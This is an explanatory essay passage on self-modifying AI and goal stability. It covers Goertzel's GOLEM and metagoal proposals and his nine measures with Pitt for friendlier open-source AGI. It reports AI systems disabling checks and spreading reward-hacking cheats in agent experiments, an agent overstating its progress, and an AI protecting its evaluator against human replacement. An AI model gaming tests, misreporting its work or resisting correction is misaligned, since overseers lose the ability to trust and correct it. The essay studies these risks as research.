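The hardware condition doesn't make clear whether "nobody" includes the AI and anyone it hires. An AI that can act in the world could pay a technician to rewire its evaluator. If "nobody" includes them, the conjecture assumes much of what it needs to prove. If it means only outsiders, the proof has to show that the AI would never choose such a plan, and that depends on the Predictor. An AI with a poor Predictor might wreck its meta-architecture by accident, even with a perfect evaluator and no outside interference.

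Making preservation part of the goal also creates a trade-off. Suppose the evaluator gives 80% of the weight to curing disease and 20% to keeping the meta-architecture. A plan that keeps the architecture and scores 0.7 on disease gets 0.76, but a plan that scraps the architecture and scores 1.0 on disease gets 0.80, so the AI chooses the second. If the designers gave preservation half the weight, the first plan would score higher, by 0.85 to 0.50. But an AI that gives preservation this much weight has a strong reason to stop people from replacing the evaluator, even after they have found the flaw that makes it overrate world C.

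Nick Tarleton had raised a related difficulty in a comment on Goertzel's 2008 post. He thought the best way to achieve a goal is nearly always to keep having it, so a helpful AI would normally protect its helpfulness without being told to. An extra goal of self-preservation would divert resources from being helpful to defending the goal system. Tarleton also asked why the AI should keep a goal in the rare cases where giving it up would achieve more of it.

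Another reader asked how the design related to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. GOLEM doesn't require proof and replaces programs based on predictions, but in exchange it keeps some parts off limits. Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". He said GOLEM could be built in a similarly rigorous and infeasible way, or with heuristic program search, which usually finds good programs but guarantees nothing. A proof looks harder for the heuristic version, the one someone could build, and Goertzel did not know how strong the assumptions about the heuristics would have to be to get an interesting theorem without a hideously complex proof.

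### Would it tamper with its own score?

Tim Tyler commented that the first thing to prove about such a system is that it won't wirehead, which means tampering with its own measure of success instead of achieving its goal. Goertzel replied that GOLEM could do this only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that the meta-architecture stays the same would also rule out wireheading.

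That reply relies on a proof he did not have, but the design has a better defence. Suppose the Searcher finds a program that would rewire the evaluator to give every world 1.0. The *present* evaluator scores the world this would lead to, and if people there are miserable, the score is low. Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An agent that judges future outcomes by the goals it will have by then has a reason to adopt trivially easy goals, but that reason disappears if it judges them by its current goals and correctly anticipates how modifying itself will change its behaviour. GOLEM's selection rule uses current goals, though the result assumes an ideally rational agent and GOLEM would have to rely on whatever Predictor it had found.

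The defence weakens if the evaluator depends on people. Goertzel suggested running it on CAV, so that the scores would reflect the values of a living population. If the evaluator scores a future world by the values of the people living in it, the AI could raise its scores by changing what people want, for instance by persuading them to be content with very little. Using the values people hold today would remove this incentive, but the AI would then hold future generations to today's opinions.

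### Predictions about situations unlike the past

The Tester can check a Predictor only against the AI's past record. That record is least useful at the most important moments, when the Metaprogram installs a program more intelligent than any before it, because the Predictor then has to forecast the effects of something without precedent. Goertzel does not discuss this problem in the post.

It can reverse the choice in the earlier example. Suppose program 1 would control power grids, which no previous program has done. The Predictor has an excellent record on other tasks and estimates a 70% chance of world A, but the real chance is 10%. Program 1 is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, about half as much as program 2, but the Metaprogram still installs program 1. The AI could discover the mistake afterwards and choose a better Predictor, if it can still operate after the damage.

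Each time GOLEM's Predictor assesses a more intelligent successor, it faces the same uncertainty that Goertzel and Pitt cited as an objection to proofs of Friendliness. Small steps would help, since a program only slightly more intelligent than the last one is easier to predict, but the selection rule doesn't favor them. The Metaprogram would take a very large step if the Predictor gave that step a slightly higher expected score than a small one.

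### Goals that have to change

Bob Mottram objected that systems with inflexible goals are on a path to extinction, because any goal more elaborate than survival eventually breaks down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run but wanted a strategy for the medium term. He imagined people gradually becoming godlike over a thousand years, while AGIs kept to humanity's collective goals long enough for those people to remain themselves.

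The evaluator would need some updating even in the medium term. For example, if the goal mentions healthy heartbeats, the evaluator will need revising when people start replacing their hearts with pumps that do not beat. Goertzel considered this much harder than keeping a formally defined goal, because someone has to build an evaluator that changes the details of the goal while preserving its spirit, which is, in his words, "a very subjective thing". Giving the evaluator its own GOLEM architecture only moves the problem, because that evaluator would need another one above it, a "Chinese Grandparent". The series has to end in a human being, CAV or hard-wired code.

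With CAV as the top-level goal, Goertzel expected that the system would not stay consistent with "legacy human" goals forever, because dealing with a superhuman AGI would change what people want. GOLEM would then be steadfast only in that it kept following what people wanted as that changed. Most people might prefer this, but it gives up the fixed standard that protected the AI from accumulating errors.

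Goertzel returned to the question in 2020 with a goal that includes its own improvement: achieve A, create a better version of this whole goal in the same spirit, and fulfil the new version. Repeating this produces a series of goals. He tentatively argued that consecutive goals become almost identical far along the series, as successive drawings of a fractal curve do. But the early steps can be large, and an AGI with human-like goals would be at the beginning of the series. He knew of no reason why such an AGI would avoid radical drift before its goals settled.

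### Metagoals instead of fixed parts

By 2024, Goertzel had come to doubt that making part of an AI unchangeable would work at or above the human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the AI can ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change what it cannot change itself. He also rejects having one AI act as the guardian of another. These objections apply directly to GOLEM, which depends on fixed parts.

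His alternative is to give the AI a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. The simplest one tells the AI to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

Here G(t) stands for the AI's goals at time t, N is a length of time, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If the last change was 0.1 and c is 0.5, the next change must be below 0.05 and the one after that below 0.025, so all future changes add up to less than 0.1. If c is 0.9, they can add up to almost 0.9, nine times the last change.

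Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the AI will settle down. Suppose a rule F maps each point in a space to a point in the same space, and multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed c < 1. If the space has no gaps, the theorem guarantees that F leaves exactly one point where it is, and that applying F repeatedly leads toward that point from any start. For Goertzel, a "point" is a probability distribution over the AI's possible states, including its goals, and F describes how the distribution changes over a longer period. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the AI should approach a statistical equilibrium in which its goals fluctuate only slightly. He gives rough sketches rather than full proofs, and lists seven ways the argument could fail, including a metagoal that is too weak, rare catastrophic shocks, and a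 distance measure d that misses the differences people care about.

The central step has a more basic gap, because the metagoal makes each AI's successive changes shrink, but the theorem applies only if two AIs with different goals become more alike. If goals are positions on a line, one AI might move from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 0.7 to 0.8, with each later move half the size of the one before. Both obey the metagoal (for any c above 0.5), but they settle near 0.4 and 0.9, as far apart as they started. Goertzel includes multiple equilibria among his seven possible failures, but here they arise from the metagoal working as he intended.

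If the theorem did apply, that would be worse for anyone who wants to keep an AI's original goals, because the AI would reach the same unique equilibrium whatever goals it started with. A kind AGI and a cruel one with the same F would end up with the same distribution of goals.

Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, and compares the result to a damped oscillator that trembles around a resting point. But the metagoal only limits the size of each move and has nothing like an oscillator's spring to pull the goals back. Goals that move by 0.01 in a random direction each time will then typically be about 1 away from the start after 10,000 moves. GOLEM's unchanging evaluator supplies such a pull, which is a reason to keep something like it despite Goertzel's doubts about fixed parts.

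More elaborate versions let the AI revise the metagoal and even the measure d. To handle a changing measure, Goertzel adds a "super-metric" that is chosen once and never changed, so the design still has a fixed element at a higher level. He also suggests hybrid metagoals that let goals evolve gradually when this looks feasible and keep them stable when too much is uncertain.

### Self-modifying systems in practice

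The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working system that somewhat resembles GOLEM. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, and had it modify its own code. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of working versions to build on. Like GOLEM, the system uses a fixed outside measure of success instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. However, it has no Predictor, because it tests each version directly, and its underlying language model stays the same. The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

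In a separate experiment, some versions improved their scores by disabling part of the check they were supposed to pass. As with program 3 in the worked example, a search for high scores turned up programs that scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers could also try out each version, which GOLEM could not always do, since nobody can safely test a superhuman AGI by releasing it and seeing what happens.

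Goertzel's own recent evidence is an anecdote in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* about an agent called Max Botnick. Max runs on OmegaClaw, an architecture that adds symbolic memory and reasoning to a language model. In 2026 Goertzel gave Max a mathematical paper on honesty he had produced with other AI models. Max objected that an agent cannot correct inconsistencies between separate parts of its memory if it never compares them, and proposed mandatory scheduled audits. It cited an earlier test of seven of its beliefs about itself, in which its own checks had found nothing wrong but a colleague's challenge had exposed inflated claims. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper.

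The post's subtitle describes the agent as reprogramming itself accordingly. When Goertzel asked a few days later, however, Max replied that it had built and validated pieces of the audit system but was not yet running them in its continuous loop. Max also said in one message that the outside challenge in the earlier test had exposed five inflated beliefs, and in another that it had exposed two. The episode did not test whether Max's goals stay the same through repeated rewrites. But if Max's objection is right, it supports the part of GOLEM that Goertzel's friend had joked about, a judge outside the system who checks it without waiting for it to notice a problem.

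## Nine ways to make open-source AGI more likely to be friendly

GOLEM relies on a single judge outside the AI. Goertzel and Pitt would instead spread the work of keeping an AGI on course among its designers, its teachers, the public and other AGIs. They list nine measures:

1. Build the AGI so that it can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge people have.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
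3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the Global Brain, the network of people, computers and the internet regarded as one information system.
6. Help people with opposing views reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Develop the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software.
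9. Build advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Goertzel and Pitt call this "biasing" the odds. They want AGIs to be significantly more likely than not to be Friendly, but they think nobody can estimate how much the measures would help. A project that adopted all nine still wouldn't know its chance of success.

A "hard takeoff" could defeat several of the nine measures at once, so they are not independent safeguards. In a hard takeoff, an AGI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence within days or even minutes. People would have no time to guide it, other AGIs could not restrain it, and ethical theory would not keep up. The person who posted the paper on LessWrong, in a thread called *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought the approach would fail in a hard takeoff but might work otherwise.

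### Open or closed development

Goertzel and Pitt prefer open development, though they call this an intuition. They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They expect outsiders to find flaws in public code and designs. They also doubt that a closed group can keep an AGI safe from bad actors, because someone might corrupt its leaders, seize its work by force or persuade a member to defect.

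In his 2015 article on superintelligence, Goertzel used this argument against Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He accused them of "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that the world can trust only a small, exceptionally rational group to build a superintelligence. Bostrom had written that an international project might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world, and that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project with a single scientist. Goertzel thought governments were very unlikely to arrange such a project. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the idea "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the chosen few.

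Goertzel also renewed his complaint about the Scary Idea, this time against Bostrom. Goertzel thinks Bostrom argues that a disaster is possible and then writes as if it were likely. But even a modest chance of human extinction could justify a lot of precautions.

The main risk of openness, as Goertzel and Pitt conceded, is that terrorists could copy an AGI's code and turn it into something terribly destructive. They took some comfort from the fact that terrorists had made little use of published knowledge about many dangerous technologies. People who join terrorist groups tend not to be able to turn public science into working machines, though Goertzel and Pitt added that nobody could say how strong this effect was.

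It is probably weaker now, because the published technology can supply some of the missing skill. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fears of AI-assisted hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

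Moonshot therefore gave up about a tenth of the score and still released a model that did more than twice as well as its predecessor. Once the weights are public, the company cannot recall them or stop someone from training the model on the missing material. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can at least block a user who keeps asking for help with attacks. The test undermines the assumption that a malicious group must recruit its own experts, though it does not show that unskilled people could carry out a serious attack. Defenders can also use the same model to find weaknesses first.

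Goertzel still favoured openness in 2015, because he expected groups such as ISIS to develop advanced technology much more slowly than the wider technical community. Their slower progress might stop them from building the first AGI, but it would not protect a hospital with outdated software from a group years behind the leaders.

The benefits of openness have changed too. A programmer can read OpenCog's code and spot a mistake, but nobody can check a neural network's billions of numbers by reading them. Openness still helps with safety research, because outside researchers can experiment on an open-weight model in ways that a closed one does not allow.

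### Designing the mind

When they wrote the paper, Goertzel and Pitt were using OpenCog to control game characters and planned to have human players teach the characters. In an invented example, a character needs energy, which it gets from berries, and finds a basket full of them that a player left on a bench. Goertzel and Pitt connect six kinds of memory with six kinds of ethical ability, all of which matter in this example.

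| Memory | Ethical ability | What the character does |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging by similar past situations | Recalls that its teacher scolded it for taking apples |
| Sensorimotor | Sharing another person's feelings | Responds to the owner's likely distress |
| Declarative | Reasoning from principles | Infers that the basket still belongs to the owner |
| Procedural | Acting well by habit | Asks before it takes anything |
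| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | Thinks about ownership when it sees unattended goods |
| Intentional | Managing its own goals | Considers whether hunger would justify taking the berries |

They argue that an ethically mature mind balances all six. A character with only the declarative kind might know that stealing is wrong but not notice that it is about to steal.

However, these abilities make a character good only if it wants to be good. A swindler also needs to understand other people's feelings, and the character could use what it knows about the owner's distress to choose victims who won't complain. Goertzel and Pitt would begin by giving it a desire for its teacher's approval. It might then learn to leave the basket alone, or it might learn to wait until the teacher is away before taking the berries.

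Designers would choose one or more top goals, and the AGI would derive subgoals from them. Pursuing these goals would take up much, but not necessarily all, of its activity. Goertzel and Pitt think this design is safer than copying human motivation, because people often abuse unchecked power and nobody can predict what a human-like goal system would do in a mind that could outwit everyone. If the character's top goals are to keep up its energy and treat players well, it might derive the subgoals of finding wild berries and learning who owns which basket. Another top goal would be to understand the other top goals better, so that the character could balance hunger against ownership instead of swinging between them.

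To keep goals stable, Goertzel and Pitt would embed each one in a network of related concepts. If someone deleted "treat players well", the character's ideas about fairness and friendship might still have much the same effect. But the network also allows a goal's meaning to change while its name stays the same. If rough players teach the character that robbing newcomers is friendly teasing, it can rob them and still count this as treating players well. This would be the goal drift that GOLEM was meant to prevent.

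The characters that existed in 2012 had simpler top goals, such as energy, certainty and company. Goertzel and Pitt say they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

By 2015 Goertzel saw explicit goals mainly as scaffolding for the early stages. He discussed Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He thought this was a problem for AIs that maximise a simple formula, and that an AI that absorbed complex values from its dealings with people might avoid it. He admitted that such an AI could still learn the wrong lessons, which makes its teachers very important.

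### Teaching it and letting it change

Goertzel and Pitt borrow from progressive education the idea that lessons should suit the student's stage of development. The game character would learn to share berries before anyone explained justice to it as an abstract idea. Besides using words, its teachers would act out scenes, demonstrate, point things out and make their own intentions clear. They would have to follow their own rules, because a teacher who praises sharing but hoards berries gives the character conflicting lessons. If the character asks about the conflict, though, it may learn something subtler, for instance that keeping food for a sick friend is not greed.

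Not every player is a good teacher, so Goertzel and Pitt suggest weighting each player's feedback by how well other players accept them, perhaps measured by how often others seek them out again. This would filter out people whom everyone avoids, but it would also give a lot of weight to feedback from a popular gang leader.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, builds on the idea of biasing and argues that standard ethics courses would be a poor education for an AGI. They set universal principles against each other in artificial dilemmas, and a clever student may conclude that ethics has no true answers. In a filmed Harvard class, Michael Sandel asked students whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. One student suggested taking organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. Sandel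 said this spoiled the philosophical point. Cox thinks teachers should encourage such answers, because good negotiators also look for options that the original choice left out.

Cox proposes replacing the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule": do unto others as they would have you do unto them. If two players claimed the basket, the character would ask why each wanted it. One might want the berries and the other might need something to carry stones in, so both could be satisfied. On its own, the rule would also have the character help a player who wanted to rob a newcomer. Cox therefore adds that negotiators must consider people who are not present.

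A more basic problem is that a very powerful AGI may not need to negotiate. Cox gives the example of the ancient Athenians, who demanded that the weaker city of Melos surrender, arguing that the strong take what they can. He proposes giving AGIs interests in common with ours, for example by having them work in as many human languages as possible and depend on energy from living things. He accepts that AGIs will become increasingly able to break these ties, but he hopes the ties will give us more time and leave AGIs with a lasting appreciation of human culture.

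Goertzel and Pitt would also keep people involved when an AGI starts to modify itself. They would build in a strong motivation to consult people and other AGIs about each change, which is almost the opposite of confining the AGI in a sealed environment. For example, if the character wanted to find berries faster by ignoring everything else on the screen, a player could point out that it would then stop noticing when others were upset. Consultation takes time, so a rival project that skipped it would probably advance faster.

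AI has begun to speed up its own development, mostly by helping people build the next model. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much faster the research went. People supervised the work, as Goertzel and Pitt would have wanted. But such a large increase in six months gives the supervisors little time to learn to do their job well, and they come from one company rather than a diverse section of humanity.

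### Finding out what people value

A link to the Global Brain would let the game character learn from thousands of players at once. Developers could also gather people's values online and use them to set the AGI's top goals. Goertzel and Pitt cite the New Zealand police, who in 2007 invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

Today's language models have a closer link to the Global Brain than OpenCog had, because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text. That text contains cruelty as well as kindness, so training on it teaches a model a lot about human values but doesn't determine which ones it will act on.

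Goertzel and Pitt worried that the internet was a poor place to look for shared values, because people there mostly meet others who agree with them and argue in very short messages. They wanted people with radically different views to talk at length. Their model was a method used in South Africa near the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. In the game, one player might think abandoned berries are free to all, while another thinks they always belong to their owner. If they discussed the case of an owner who was ill for a week, they might agree that others could eat the berries before they rotted but would have to replace them. Such discussions on a global scale would produce CBV, the blend of values that Goertzel and Pitt wanted to give an AGI. They suggested that an AGI could moderate the discussions.

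Tessler and colleagues have since tested AI in a similar role. Their 2024 paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine, which they tried with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political issue. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how much people would endorse them. Participants then criticised a statement, and the system revised it. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, and disagreement fell in the AI-mediated groups but not in unmediated ones.

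A preference of 56% is narrow, so the main advantage of an AI mediator is that it can serve far more groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that after the critiques, the mediator gave minority views more than their share of weight. This might suit CBV, which every party has to accept, but agreeing on a statement about one issue is much easier than agreeing on the goals of an AGI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by one critic, Volpe, that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation.

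Participation is another problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A blend of values could easily leave such people out. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention is limited, and participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Goertzel and Pitt had suggested something similar for routine political decisions, with people stepping in on contentious ones. But if AI representatives also chose an AGI's values, they would be doing the work that Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do themselves.

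### A community of AGIs

Goertzel and Pitt borrowed Omohundro's idea that a society of roughly equal AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong. For example, if one game character began robbing newcomers, the others could warn people or refuse to trade with it. Goertzel and Pitt expected this to work better if the AGIs could inspect one another's thoughts. OpenCog's design included a system called Psynese to translate ideas from one AGI's mental language into another's, but nobody had built it yet.

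Recent experiments suggest that bad behaviour can spread through such a community more easily than good behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade code written just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

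An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, but their effect depended on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if it had marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A community whose members all behaved like that might well correct a deviant. But most of these communities consisted of copies of one model that rarely cheated alone, so Goertzel and Pitt's condition of "roughly similar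 ethics" is not enough.

Vaid's agents could not punish or expel a cheater, so the experiments tested how the agents influenced one another more than how well they could police one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsibility works in a team by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both requirements, so they had to decide what to sacrifice.

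With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. In the sepsis task, team members tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences accounted for 84% of the average gap.

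Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the game, this would mean appointing one character as warden. But the others might defer to the warden even if its goals went wrong, so this remedy would weaken the protection that a community of equals is supposed to provide.

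Today's agents differ from the AGIs Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. They are sessions of a language model whose weights stay fixed while they work. They have no explicit hierarchy of goals and no long upbringing among people, and they know one another only through messages and shared files. AGIs that could read one another's thoughts might detect a bad intention before it led to cheating, but they might also copy it sooner. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through the same record that let agents see one another's work.

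### Ethics theory and the case for starting early

Nobody could have run these experiments in 2012, which supports Goertzel and Pitt's view that ethical theory should develop alongside the software. At each stage, researchers would study the AGI's behavior and revise their ideas before making it more intelligent. If the game character began lying to protect its friends, the researchers would decide what they thought of such lies before giving it more influence. Goertzel and Pitt mention the AI Nanny as one way to enforce this pace, but they also want something less drastic.

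Cox drafted a law for this purpose. Anyone seeking US federal money to develop AI would have to describe how the work might affect the chances of friendly and wise AI, and check that prediction when the work ends. At least 1% of the research funds would go to studying the ethical and social side of AI. Cox deliberately left "friendly" and "wiser" undefined, because defining them is part of the research. Such a law would have little effect on the most capable systems of 2026, which private companies develop largely with their own money.

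Goertzel and Pitt's own suggestion is to build AGI sooner. Their argument has four premises:

1. The same AGI ideas take longer to develop with weaker hardware and software tools.
2. The tools will keep improving whether or not people work on AGI.
3. Slower development gives ethical theory more time to keep up.
4. Ethical theory improves most when researchers can study working systems.

Suppose, for example, that an AGI design has to pass through five stages, each needing ten times as much computing power as the one before, and that available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. A team that starts when there is only enough computing power for the first stage will take about two and a half years to reach each new stage, and about ten years to reach the last. A team that starts ten years later will have enough for all five stages at once and may rush through them in months. Both teams reach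 the last stage at about the same time, but the early team has ten years' experience with weaker systems.

The weak point is the second premise, because early success also attracts money and talent. If it raises the growth of computing power to sixfold a year, the early team reaches the last stage in about five years. That gives the world five years to study working systems, while a late start would give it ten years to think but no working systems to study. Which is better depends on the fourth premise. The experiments with teams of agents count in favour of learning from working systems, but a basic problem such as how to define Friendliness may need more time.

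Both growth rates are realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Companies buy these chips because AI has become useful, so progress in AI pays for much of the hardware that speeds it up further. Goertzel and Pitt were right that later developers would have far better tools, but they assumed the tools would improve regardless of progress in AI.

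A commenter in the LessWrong thread called this part of the paper "a little shaky" and pointed out that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the advice. Goertzel and Pitt wrote openly that the argument was why they were working on OpenCog. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the premises carefully, though it does not make the conclusion false.

Developers can no longer start on 2012 hardware, so the argument matters mostly for proposals to pause AGI work. If they stopped while chip factories kept running, they would later resume with much more computing power and could pass through several stages very quickly. A pause would be safer if it also limited the supply of chips, or if researchers used the time to learn a great deal from the systems they already had.
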